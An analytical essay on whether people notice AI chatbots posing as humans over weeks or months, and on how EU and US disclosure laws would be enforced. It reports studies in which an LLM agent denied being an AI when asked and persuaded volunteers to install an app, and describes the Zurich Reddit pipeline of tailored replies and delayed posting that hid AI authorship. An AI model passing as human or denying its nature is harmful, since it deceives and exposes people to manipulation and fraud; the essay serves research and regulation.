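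- **H1:** The agent has information about whether anyone can save, reset or copy it, and this affects what it does.
- **H2:** Events have lasting effects on its goals, resources or commitments, and it takes these into account when it acts.
- **H3:** Judges interact with it for a long time and can probe for signs that it has something at stake, such as caution, commitment and the weight it gives to past promises.
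- **H4:** Nobody can fake those signs cheaply and reliably without actually building an agent that satisfies H1 and H2.

H1 is included because a backup that nobody uses, and that the agent has no information about, can't change the agent's behaviour. The conjecture doesn't cover short conversations, so the pass rates in five- and fifteen-minute tests don't count against it.

Nobody has tested this conjecture. Brunet proposes an experiment that separately varies whether the agent believes it can be reset and whether the operator actually undoes the consequences of events. He predicts that the agent's caution and commitment will depend on its belief and its record of what it has at stake, not on what the operator can secretly do. If agents that believed they were resettable kept their promises just as carefully as the others, that would count against H1. Brunet also accepts that the conjecture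 fails if a machine can easily fake the signs of having something to lose, however long and hard judges probe.

H4 looks like the weakest of the four. A model with a persona prompt is writing a character, as a novelist does, and the character can have plenty to lose even if the model doesn't. A program could also keep a list of the persona's debts, quarrels and promises and put it in every prompt. Using the list sensibly for months would be difficult, and the poor results on outdated memories suggest that current systems would make mistakes. But this is an engineering problem, and such problems have tended to get solved.

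Brunet leaves open what a spouse or close friend would notice first. It might be a missing history, with no grudges, wear or change, or it might be a shift in values or manner. He cites a study of 248 people caring for patients with neurodegenerative disease, in which losing moral traits made patients seem like different people more than losing memory did. If people judge machines the same way, a drifting persona may raise suspicion sooner than a memory lapse.

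### People who show the same signs

Humans fail many of these tests too. They forget names, lose interest, never text first and tell the same story twice. Brunet points out that people don't perfectly reproduce their own survey answers two weeks later, so a judge should allow a suspected copy's answers to differ from the original person's as much as that person's own answers vary. A memory score of 73% is also hard to interpret as a cue, since few people could answer 500 questions about old chats without mistakes.

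It is harder to tell whether a machine is involved when several people share an account. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from romance-scam operations, most of them trafficked workers. The workers followed playbooks, pasted from scripts and handed promising victims over to senior staff, and several of them often ran one persona. A victim could therefore notice a change in style, a forgotten conversation and small inconsistencies in the persona's life story even if no machine was involved. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT in their daily work, including to draft replies from the chat history. In those conversations, a model chooses many of the words, but a human still has to remember the victim.

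Long-term inconsistency is therefore better evidence that a partner isn't who they claim to be than that the partner is a machine. Knowing that the identity is false may be more useful to a possible scam victim than knowing whether the partner is a machine.

### A study that lasts for months

Brunet proposes filling the research gap with experiments ranging from ten-minute conversations to six-month interactions. Researchers would remove one or more parts of an agent at a time, such as its memory or its ability to change with experience, and record how long judges take to detect the agent. The judges would include strangers, colleagues and close friends. I would also include accounts shared by two or three people, to find out how often judges mistake them for a machine.

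Secrecy is the main ethical obstacle to longer studies. Gressel and colleagues stopped after seven days partly because of the risks of deceiving people who might become attached. Attachment can form quickly even without deception. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 110 users of companion chatbots a new, generic chatbot. By the third week, the users saw it much as they saw their own companions.

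A longer study could avoid most of the deception by telling every volunteer at the start that each partner may be a person or a machine. Each week, volunteers would estimate the probability that a partner is a machine and give their reasons. They could also report a suspicion at any time. The conversations would stay platonic, with no requests for money. Anyone who withdrew would learn immediately who or what they had been talking to. The study would use the same safeguards as the WhatsApp study: screening for distress, alerts for worrying messages, daily human review and rules for stopping. Human partners could agree in advance to stay in touch afterwards, so the end of the study wouldn't automatically end a friendship.

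Studies that copy real people need more safeguards. Brunet would require researchers to get the person's consent, let them withdraw it, and eventually destroy the interviews used to build the copy. He would also have researchers assess the effect on spouses and friends, who would have to doubt someone they love as part of the study.

Volunteers who know a machine may be present will look harder for it than people usually do. The time they take to detect it would therefore probably be shorter than the time it could go unnoticed by someone with no reason to look.

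## Whether people notice when no one has told them to look

The week-long WhatsApp study by Gressel and colleagues appears to be the longest controlled test of people who had no reason to suspect a machine. The researchers told the volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online, and that both of their partners were people. One was a person, recruited from the first author's university and given six hours of training. The other was an LLM agent, which ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both had similar invented lives and worked from seven-day plans based on scammers' playbooks. On the fourth day, for example, the agent's instructions were to win sympathy by claiming to be ill.

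On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fraudulent investment platform of a real scam. The agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers and the human 18%, or about 10 people against 4. The volunteers had sent 70–80% of their messages to the agent, and one called its company "almost addictive". In a questionnaire at the end, they also reported trusting the agent more overall (p = 0.007), with the clearest differences in emotional trust and the feeling of connection.

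The human partners may explain part of the gap. They chatted as part of their regular work and lacked the months of practice that real scammers have. The two partners also recommended different apps, one for puzzles and one for productivity, so some volunteers may have found one app more useful than the other. Because of these differences, the study doesn't show that a machine wins more trust than a skilled scammer, but it does show that people can have daily contact with a machine for a week without becoming wary of it.

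### What happened to the doubts

Some volunteers did wonder whether they were talking to an AI. One asked the agent whether it was using AI to answer, because its replies were so nice and caring. The agent, which had instructions to deny being an AI, replied that it was typing between work projects. "I believed him", the volunteer wrote afterwards, and soon felt sure that the partner was a software developer who missed his parents and got bored working from home. When the agent forgot someone's name, an apology was enough to allay suspicion. Nearly all the volunteers who reported doubts eventually decided that the partner was human.

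Each of these reactions is reasonable by itself. People do forget names, and someone who believes both partners are people will look for a human explanation first. The volunteers also had an unusual reason to trust their partners, who had both introduced themselves as part of the study team. A scammer who writes unexpectedly is a stranger, so the targets may start out more suspicious. But the volunteers came mostly from a university community, and Gressel and colleagues think they were more familiar with technology than typical victims.

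The sample was also small, and 10 of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew before the end. The researchers attributed the withdrawals to lack of time or interest. A few of those who lost interest may have found one of the partners odd.

People with doubts often avoid asking outright. *RealityTest* (2026) surveyed 503 British adults, and 62.6% said they had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in customer service. It then showed 784 people from 49 countries the last message of an imaginary conversation and asked what they would say next to find out which they were talking to. Only 31% of the answers asked directly, and 37% contained no clear test, partly because some people had misunderstood the task.

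Direct questions were less common in dating scenarios, probably because they could offend a real match. Participants in those scenarios were more likely to ask for something a machine might not be able to do, such as a video call. All of these participants had instructions to find out, so someone with only a slight doubt about a real match presumably asks even less often.

### Hindsight or an easier question

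After the trust questionnaire, Gressel and colleagues told the volunteers that one partner had been an AI and asked which. Twenty of the 22 were right, and guessing would produce a result that good only about once in 16,500 tries. The researchers find it paradoxical that people who had trusted the agent so much could identify it so easily. They think hindsight bias is the most plausible explanation. Once the volunteers learned that an AI was involved, they probably reinterpreted oddities they had overlooked or excused.

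Hindsight bias usually means believing, once you know the outcome, that you saw it coming. It may well have coloured the reasons volunteers gave for their choice, but it can't explain why they chose correctly, because nobody had yet told them which partner was the AI. If the two had seemed equally human, the volunteers would have found oddities in the wrong one just as often, so something about the week must have pointed to the agent.

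Volunteers may have identified the AI without noticing any sign of a machine. The message that revealed the deception compared the study to romance scams and described the AI as "designed to build trust". Volunteers had typically trusted the agent more and written to it far more, so this description could have led many to the right answer. Others may have recognised the human, for example because a colleague who fitted the chats in at work seemed less devoted.

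Even if the cues were good, the reveal had made the question much easier. Before it, a volunteer would have had to notice that something was wrong with one partner, and then give up the belief that both were people. Afterwards, the volunteer knew that exactly one was a machine and only had to compare them.

As an invented example, suppose each volunteer forms an impression of how machine-like a partner is. The impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, one for humans and one for machines, and a volunteer who compares one human with one machine tells them apart correctly 91% of the time, as in the study. Now suppose someone with equally accurate impressions judges a single partner, and calls it a machine only if that seems more likely than not. How often this judge identifies a machine depends heavily on how common they expect machines to be.

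| Share of partners the judge expects to be machines | Machines recognised | Humans wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 17% |
| 10% | 41% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 7% | 0.04% |

A judge who expected 1% of partners to be machines would recognise one or two of 22 machines. The volunteers probably expected even fewer, because the researchers had told them that both partners were people. Their trust during the week is therefore compatible with their accuracy afterwards, even if they remembered the chats without bias.

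Changing the order of the questions would help separate the explanations. Researchers could first ask volunteers to describe anything odd about either partner, then to estimate the probability that each was an AI, and only then reveal that one of them was. If volunteers had noticed the important oddities at the time, their first answers should mention most of these oddities.

Unsuspecting people do sometimes notice a machine quickly. Most of the volunteers in the video calls run by Barrington and colleagues said they did. They too answered after being told about the machine, but an unnatural face is probably hard to dismiss for ten minutes.

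### Months among strangers

Outside the laboratory, machines have passed as human for more than a week among people who hadn't been told about them, though mostly in short encounters. In 2022, Meta entered a program called Cicero in an online league for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero played 40 games against 82 people between 19 August and 13 October and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

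No message during a game showed that a player thought Cicero was an AI. In a chat after one game, a player said that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but the other players didn't pursue the suggestion. The players learned that Cicero was an AI when the researchers told them at the end of the project.

The eight weeks included only 72 hours of play. The website hid usernames during games, so players couldn't track an opponent from game to game and grow suspicious. Cicero sent 5,277 messages, about 22 per opponent in each game, and could keep to the subject of the game. Some of its messages contradicted its own plans or the position on the board. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that these mistakes didn't raise suspicion because players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn and because humans make similar mistakes. Players who had doubts also had little to gain from voicing them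 mid-game.

Researchers at the University of Zurich kept up a deception for about four months on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers' accounts commented on 1,061 posts without disclosing that language models had written the comments. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), their own draft report, describes the procedure:

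1. A model filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. In some cases, another model inferred the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts.
3. Language models wrote 16 possible replies, and an LLM judge picked a winner through a knockout tournament.
4. A researcher checked the reply for harmful content.
5. The account posted it after a random delay, typically of about 15 minutes.

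The first and last steps removed two familiar giveaways, ignorance of recent news and instant replies. Depending on the version, between 9% and 18% of the AI comments earned the forum's award for changing someone's view, compared with 3% of comments by humans. According to the draft, users never raised concerns that an AI might have written the comments.

The experiment came to light because the researchers disclosed it. The forum's moderators told users that they had learned of it from a message the researchers sent them (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*). Reddit's chief legal officer wrote that the company hadn't known about it either, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

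But Reddit had already acted against many of the accounts. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the comments, counts 34 accounts, but when the moderators told users about the experiment, they listed only 13 that were still active. Reddit had removed the others for violating its terms of service, apparently without realising that they belonged to one experiment. It may have detected signs of automation, or something unrelated to AI, such as how the researchers had set up the accounts. If automation was the reason, this would be another case, like the fox8 botnet, in which account data identified machines whose writing looked human.

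The users' silence is weaker evidence than it seems. In their announcement, the moderators had to reassure users that discussing the fake accounts there would not break one of the forum's rules, so users who had doubts earlier may have kept them to themselves or moved on. The accounts also posted 1,532 comments in total, fewer than two for each post, so most people who met one probably saw a single comment or a short exchange. Four months is long enough to test a platform's defences, but no user had to interact with the same machine for that long.

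### Warnings

Warning people that machines may be present does not ensure that they can identify them. For *LLMs Among Us* (2024), researchers at the University of Notre Dame set up their own server on the social network Mastodon, where people discussed politics with each other and with AI accounts in three rounds of four days each. The participants knew from the start that some accounts were bots, but not how many. When asked to identify the bots after each round, they were right only 42% of the time.

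In the University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us*, participants judged whether accounts were human or bots less accurately than the roughly 50% expected from tossing a coin. One possible reason is that they tended to assume accounts were human, which would lead to many mistakes if most were bots. Their judgements depended far more on which of ten personas a bot used than on which model it ran on. The paper describes two of the least detected personas as organised, strategic women who shared their political opinions.

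In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024) showed discussion threads to more than 1,000 people, who were also bad at separating bots from humans. These people only read the threads, so the earlier participants' poor results may not be only because they were too busy with the discussion to look closely.

These participants had a general warning, as did the interrogators in Jones and Bergen's games. The WhatsApp volunteers did much better after a specific warning that one of two partners they already knew was a machine. A dating app could tell all its users that some profiles are fake, but they still wouldn't know which match to doubt. An alert about a particular account would be more useful, if the app had good enough evidence to send one.

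### Practice and feedback

Seeing more mixed human and AI content online doesn't seem to help people tell the two apart, and may make the AI's text seem more human, according to a study cited in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025). *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises research in which early attempts at training raised people's accuracy on text by GPT-3, a model from 2020, only to about 55%.

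According to the same summary, people who use language models for writing every day identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to specific cues. They may do better than forum readers, who never find out who wrote what, because they know that a machine wrote every sentence of the drafts they ask for.

*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) supports this with an experiment in which 254 native Czech speakers saw pairs of texts and had to say which one a human had written. Those who were told immediately whether they were right became more accurate and better at judging when to trust their own answers. Those without feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most confident. Participants started with false ideas about machine text, including how rigid its style would be.

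The middle schoolers in *Detecting AI Impostors* took part in live conversations rather than reading finished texts. In each game, three pupils chatted with three AI players that imitated them, voted on whom to remove, and at the end saw who had been human. The pupils voted for an AI player 79.3% of the time on the first day and 86.7% on the second. They improved even though the researchers had given the AI players more personal information between the two days, which made the AI players write more like the pupils.

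This evidence is encouraging but modest. The simple comparison between the two days could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10), although an analysis of the 215 individual votes that allowed for differences between pupils found a clearer effect. The starting level is also less impressive than it looks, because three of a pupil's five fellow players were machines, so a random vote would be right 60% of the time at first. One of those machines was also pretending to be that pupil, who would almost certainly have recognised it.

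The pupils' messages changed more than their scores. The share of sampled messages that used something the AI players couldn't know or do rose from 3.0% on the first day to 15.4% on the second. One pupil asked, "WHAT COLOR'S THE WALL?" Random chatter fell from 37.7% to 9.0%, while messages that coordinated votes rose from 12.6% to 24.4%, so part of the gain may reflect better teamwork, which wouldn't help someone in a private chat. The wall question also works only when people are in the same room. The AI players ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

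All these people knew that they were looking for AI. The school study acknowledges that this made the pupils more suspicious than people usually are online. None of the training studies tested whether people later notice a machine without being told to look. To find out, researchers could train half of a group and then, some weeks later, invite everyone to an apparently unrelated study in which one partner is a machine. If the trained half did better only after a reminder, training would have improved their ability to detect AI without making them more likely to look for it unprompted.

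### People taken for machines

More suspicious judges would catch more machines but also wrongly accuse more humans. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 strangers in the earlier example are machines. A judge who expects half of all partners to be machines would catch 83 of them and wrongly accuse about 1,700 humans. A judge who expects 1% would catch only 7 but wrongly accuse about 4 humans. If both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the less suspicious judge would be making the better choice.

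Mistaking an AI for a human and mistaking a human for an AI aren't equally bad when a scammer is after someone's savings. A person can act on a weak suspicion without accusing anybody. Refusing to send money to a stranger, or to install an app for one, does little harm even if the stranger is human.

Moderators have a harder choice, because they must admit or reject each applicant. In a passage quoted in *The Future of Forums is Lies, I Guess*, the software engineer Kyle Kingsbury describes screening applications to a Mastodon community during a flood of fake ones from language models. A wrong decision, he writes, "costs a real human being their connection to a niche community". Writers can suffer too, as some Amazon reviewers now accuse books of being AI-generated. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* notes that these reviewers may or may not be able to recognise AI text.

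Some people's writing may be mistaken for AI more often than others'. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* ran an old but freely available detector on 59,947 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts by people who were probably autistic as AI-generated, and 1.5% of the others. The gap is small and concerns software, but people who judge strangers by how formal or unusual their writing seems could make the same mistake more often.

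## How disclosure laws would be enforced against a chatbot that passes as human

People who aren't looking for a machine rarely report one, so the European Union and a growing number of US states now require someone to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. The laws differ in who must disclose this, when they must do it, and whether the duty depends on how human the system seems.

### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

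Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph covers providers, the companies or individuals that develop an AI system and put it into use under their own name. They must design any system that talks directly with people so that those people learn it is an AI by the start of the first interaction. The duty does not apply if this is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". It also does not apply to systems that a law authorises for investigating crime, so police may be able to use an AI undercover agent that passes as human.

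The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what counts as telling someone they are talking to an AI. A visible label or an opening message is enough, but a line in the terms and conditions, a hidden watermark or the bare word "assistant" is not. One prominent notice is usually sufficient, though AI companions are likely to need periodic reminders because users may become attached to them. The guidelines set no interval for these reminders. A system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever a person asks or seems confused. The agent in the week-long WhatsApp study would have failed this requirement because it denied being an AI when a volunteer asked.

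A 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, gave providers of existing systems until 2 December to comply with the duty to mark AI-generated content, but it didn't delay the separate duty to tell people they are talking to an AI. The EU's code of practice, published in June 2026, covers only the marking and labelling of content, so companies that run chatbots have the guidelines to follow but no agreed checklist.

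### State laws in the US

California's BOT Act, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot online to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity, but only if the deception is meant to sell something or influence a vote. Anyone who discloses the bot is not liable under it. The secret experiment on r/ChangeMyView would probably have fallen outside the act, because the researchers were trying to change opinions and had nothing to sell.

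*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists twelve states that had passed laws specifically for companion chatbots by September 2026. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are already in force. Those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require clear disclosure, and all but Hawaii's exempt bots with narrow business uses.

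The laws differ most in when they require disclosure. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) has the simplest rule, requiring a notice to every user at the start and then every three hours. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually called SB 243, requires disclosure to adults only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human. Washington's law, summarised by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), sets a stricter schedule for minors and requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human to users of any age.

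The table compares these laws with Article 50. The New York penalty comes from Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* and the Washington one from Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*.

| Law | Notice to adults | Notice to minors | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | By the first interaction; reminders where risks are higher | The same, in a form children understand | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
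| New York | At the start (at most once a day) and every three hours | The same | Attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |
| California, SB 243 | Only if a reasonable person would be misled; no set times | Every three hours, if the operator knows the user's age | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| Washington (from 2027) | At the start and every three hours | Every hour | Injured users can sue; a court may triple damages, up to $25,000 |

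A reminder that is due after three hours may never appear, even in a long relationship. A WhatsApp volunteer who did the agreed minimum would have chatted with the agent for less than three hours all week, but would have seen New York's opening notice seven times. The start of an interaction is also harder to identify in a text thread than in an app that the user opens and closes.

### The two laws of autumn 2026

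California and New York have since added stricter rules for minors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *SB 1119* (2026) on 10 September. From July 2027, operators that admit children must tell them that they are dealing with an AI and repeat this "periodically during extended interactions". Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from telling a child that it is human, conscious or capable of emotion. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can chat for only one hour at a time and two hours a day, which is too short to reach California's earlier three-hour reminder.

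The reminder for minors seems to end before its replacement begins. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that SB 1119 repeals the earlier rules for minors and takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties start six months later. The reasonable-person rule from SB 243 still applies to adults.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the state's law on 28 October (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The law, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), covers general chatbots as well as companions. From 1 January 2027, a chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is human, is alive or has human emotions. Operators may allow this only for users they have determined, by an approved method, to be adults. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

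Both laws also restrict how chatbots use memory with minors. In New York, a chatbot may not use personal matters that a minor revealed more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. California requires operators to turn off memory across conversations by default for children. A chatbot would struggle to keep up a convincing friendship for weeks without memory, so these limits could affect long relationships more than another disclosure notice would.

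### Duties that depend on what people notice

An earlier draft of California's SB 243 was much like New York's rule. It required notices to every user at the start and every three hours, according to LegiPlex's comparison of the bill's versions. The final law replaced this with a test of whether a reasonable person "would be misled to believe" that they were interacting with a human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law doesn't explain how to apply this test.

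Whether a chatbot misleads people depends largely on the setting. Someone who downloads an app advertised as an AI girlfriend knows that it's a program, however human it sounds, so the operator could argue that nobody is misled. If the same model texts a stranger from an ordinary phone number, the stranger has no such clue. The persona matters too, as it did in the Turing tests, and users of companion apps often write it themselves, so something a user typed could change the operator's duty to disclose.

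California's law may also fail to protect users who think there's an even chance that their partner is a machine, because they haven't been misled into believing it is human. Article 50 probably would protect them, because the partner's nature isn't obvious to them. Article 50 also makes providers show that the exception applies, whereas in California a user who sues would normally have to prove that a reasonable person would have been misled.

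Turing tests give only indirect evidence on either question, because their interrogators are looking for a machine and a reasonable person on a dating app may not be. The WhatsApp study gives more direct evidence, although the researchers had falsely told the volunteers that both partners were people. A court that relied on how accurately alert interrogators detect machines would underestimate how easily ordinary users are misled.

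As machines become more convincing, both tests should cover more of them. In its guidelines, the European Commission says AI is becoming harder to recognise, so it limits the "obvious" exception to cases with almost no doubt left. A coding assistant for professional developers still qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot that customers might take for an employee doesn't. The Commission adds that people who are generally aware of chatbots may still not recognise one when they meet it.

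At the same time, violations become harder for the people affected to notice. In an invented example, 1,000 of 100,000 strangers online are undisclosed machines. Everyone expects one stranger in ten to be a machine, and complains whenever they think a stranger is more likely to be a machine than a human. The table compares what happens when people's impressions are as accurate as those assumed earlier for the WhatsApp volunteers and when they are less accurate.

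| Accuracy when comparing one human with one machine | Complaints about machines | Complaints about humans |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | about 410 | about 1,700 |
| 70% | about 5 | about 40 |

The number of violations is the same in both rows, but a regulator who counted complaints would think the problem had almost disappeared. Most complaints would also be about humans, so the regulator would need other evidence before accusing anyone.

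New York's rule for minors bans outputs that suggest the chatbot is human, whether or not a particular child believes them. The law's test for deceptive outputs includes their effect on "credulous and unthinking minors", so an operator can't defend itself by arguing that a sensible teenager would not have been deceived.

### Companies that an inspector can test

An inspector who suspects a known company can open an account, see whether a notice appears, keep chatting for three hours to see whether it appears again, and ask the chatbot whether it is human. She doesn't have to detect a machine, so the test works equally well however convincing the chatbot is. Notices required at fixed times are the easiest to check, because the company's own records should show when each one appeared.

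In the EU, national market surveillance authorities enforce Article 50, as they do other product rules. The AI Office, part of the Commission, is responsible for chatbots whose provider also developed the underlying model. Anyone affected may complain, and authorities can also act without a complaint. Fines for small and medium-sized companies are capped at the lower of the two maximums, so a start-up with a turnover of €1 million could owe at most €30,000.

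SB 1119 goes further by requiring independent audits. Operators that admit children must have their first audit by January 2029, or before launch if that comes later, and another every two years. They must give the auditor access to the necessary documents and keep those documents for as long as the chatbot runs and for five years afterward. The auditor signs the report under penalty of perjury. The attorney general receives a summary and can request the full report for cause.

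The audits required by SB 1119 deal with children's safety. An operator that excludes minors only has to check ages and publish how it does so. Nobody would routinely audit whether its adult users receive a notice. A new model can also change a chatbot's character overnight, although SB 1119 requires an extra audit before a major change that, according to the risk assessment, will increase the danger to children.

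There have been few enforcement actions because most of these laws are new or haven't taken effect. Eight US states brought the largest recent action, against OpenAI in October 2026, under general consumer protection law. Levy reports that the states accuse the company of hurting children and deceiving adults. The case offers little guidance on finding a chatbot whose operator is hiding, because ChatGPT is a named product with a known owner.

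### Operators who hide

Somebody who connects a model to a dating app and gives it a false life story may count as a provider under Article 50 of the EU AI Act. The Act applies to operators outside the EU if people inside it receive the output. But it defines a provider as someone acting under their own name or trademark, and a scammer avoids doing that, so a court might have to decide. The US companion chatbot laws are even less likely to apply. California's SB 243 regulates people who make a companion chatbot platform available, and a scammer who texts strangers probably doesn't do that. The BOT Act is more likely to apply if the scammer is selling a fake investment.

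Under the guidelines, the duty to disclose doesn't cover AI drafts if a person is the main partner in the conversation and properly reviews the drafts before sending them. Many of the scam workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT this way. Article 50 wouldn't require them to disclose the AI's role, though their fraud would still be a crime.

If the operator has a duty to disclose, an investigator must first find them. The conversation may offer few clues, but running a chatbot leaves other records.

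The logs of a company that runs a model for customers could show whether an operator told the model to deny being an AI, because the company receives the persona prompt as well as the conversation. A novelist or game designer could write the same instruction, so it doesn't prove deception by itself, but it would be strong evidence if the operator was also running hundreds of chats at once. The instruction could also establish the intent to mislead that California's BOT Act requires.

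An operator can avoid these logs by running an open-weight model on their own computers. Interrogators couldn't reliably recognise one such model, Llama 3.1, even after 15 minutes. Article 50 applies to finished systems, including open-source ones, but not to the model alone. The European Commission can only encourage developers to build disclosure into the models they release.

Platforms can compare accounts in ways that users can't. Reddit had removed most of the accounts used in the r/ChangeMyView experiment before the experiment became public, and outside researchers found the fox8 botnet from public tweets alone. Even a messaging service that can't read encrypted messages may detect that one device runs 200 accounts. But a platform that only carries other people's content isn't liable under Article 50, so the law gives it no direct reason to investigate.

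A scammer eventually has to tell the victim where to send money, and investigators can then use bank records and account registration details to trace a person. Those records would prove who received the money, but not that a machine wrote the messages. This method also fails when nobody asks for money, as was the case with the Zurich researchers and Meta's Diplomacy program.

New York's attorney general must maintain a website where the public can report suspected violations involving minors, and SB 1119 requires operators to accept reports about risks to children. Complaints are more useful if they include concrete details, such as a phone number, a payment request or the same life story told to two people. A regulator could then group reports about the same operator even if none of the victims had realised they were talking to a machine.

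Insiders can reveal a deception even if no one has detected it, as the r/ChangeMyView researchers did with their own experiment. Gressel and colleagues interviewed romance-scam insiders who described how they used AI, but most were trafficked workers who could hardly have gone to a regulator while they were captive. Automation may reduce this source of evidence, because replacing workers with software leaves fewer potential witnesses.

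**Court discovery.** In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including prompts and message logs. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) notes that several new laws let individuals sue, including Oregon's and Washington's, and predicts that this will encourage stricter compliance. A plaintiff can sometimes sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to make a platform identify them. But the plaintiff must already suspect that the account is a chatbot, and under SB 243 must have suffered an injury, and an operator abroad may ignore the court.

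In the cases described here, researchers, platforms or the operators themselves exposed the machines. Regulators who waited for victims to notice would probably have missed most of these cases.

### Whether notices change what people believe or do

Someone who has been deceived can change their mind as soon as they see a notice. Nearly all the WhatsApp volunteers picked out the agent once they knew that one partner was an AI. A notice on the agent's account would have identified it before they had spent a week coming to trust it.

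Users of companion apps, by contrast, usually know they are talking to a program, so a reminder wouldn't correct a false belief. Hwang and colleagues observed attachment within three weeks in people who knew they were talking to a chatbot. This suggests that knowing this doesn't prevent attachment, though the study didn't test a legal notice.

Repetition may weaken a notice further. Citing earlier research, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) warn in *Disclosure by Design* that users get used to labels and stop paying attention. The European Commission also worries about this effect, which it calls "banner blindness", and recommends adapting notices to the situation. A message that appears when a user is about to follow the chatbot's medical advice might work better than the same message repeated every three hours.

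Reminders could still change behaviour without changing beliefs, for instance by interrupting an overlong session. Washington will require reminders for minors every hour and neighbouring Oregon every three hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. Comparing how long teenagers in the two states keep chatting may soon provide some evidence. But Oregon's reminders must also suggest a break and Washington's don't have to, so any difference couldn't be attributed to timing alone. A company could isolate the effect of timing by randomly assigning users to different schedules that all meet the legal minimum, then measuring time spent, trust in the chatbot's advice and contact with other people.

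### Whether the laws bind only the honest

Supporters of disclosure laws can point out that a few companies handle a great many conversations. According to figures cited by Gausen and colleagues, the companion platform Character.AI reports 20,000 user queries a second, or about 1.7 billion a day. A regulator can find such a company, inspect its app and fine it. If the largest operators comply, most people who talk to a chatbot will be told that it is one, even if thousands of small operators ignore the law.

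The opposing argument is that people are most likely to be fooled in conversations where disclosure laws are hard to enforce. Gausen and colleagues note that whoever deploys a model can leave out the notice, and that there may be no central platform for a regulator to audit. A romance scammer already risks prison for fraud, so a fine for a missing label adds little deterrence. Disclosure could help scammers if people came to assume that any chat partner without a label was human.

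Both arguments are right about different operators, but the second undervalues the laws' effect on operators between the two extremes. Many undisclosed chatbots may belong to ordinary businesses, such as a dating site that wants its customers to keep paying or a shop that doesn't want to admit it has replaced its staff. These businesses have bank accounts, employees and a reputation, and stand to lose more from a fine or a lawsuit than they gain by hiding the chatbot. The laws also make cases against them easier to prove. To show fraud, a prosecutor generally has to prove that someone lied to obtain money, whereas under Article 50 it can be enough to show that an AI wrote the messages and nobody told the recipient.

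Disclosure law will usually matter to a scammer abroad who uses an open-weight model only after police investigate the scammer for something else. If they seize the scammer's computers in a fraud case, they may find the prompts that told the model to pose as a person, and can then add a charge for failing to disclose the chatbot. Until then, a bank that delays suspicious transfers protects potential victims more than disclosure law does, and it can do so without knowing whether a person or a machine asked for the money.

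## Making machines identify themselves, or people prove they are human

Disclosure laws work only if someone can find the operator, and detection will fail if machines stop differing from people in recognisable ways. Some researchers therefore think it is a mistake to rely on detection. They would rather have models truthfully identify themselves as AI, have software watermark AI text as it is generated, or give people a way to prove they are human.

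Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, argue that detection always relies on something AI can't do yet. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, worked because programs couldn't read distorted letters, but now programs can. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, cites research on a puzzle-solving program that caught up with each new defence within months. Better detectors of AI text wouldn't be enough, in Adler and colleagues' view, because someone could use AI to run many fake accounts that deceive people while only reposting what real people wrote.

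The best detectors still catch nearly all fully machine-written documents, but they remain unproven on chats in which current models play a human character.

### Models that say what they are

In March 2026, Gausen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, proposed "disclosure by design", under which a model says it is an AI whenever someone asks directly, whatever character it is playing. A company that builds a chatbot on another developer's model can leave out an AI label more easily than it can remove behaviour the developer has trained into the model.

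The proposal separates a model's identity from the roles it plays. The model must answer truthfully when asked "Are you a human?", but a companion chatbot can say yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" because that question is about a role. If a user playing a fantasy game asks whether the wizard is really an AI, the model should step out of the role, answer, and offer to continue.

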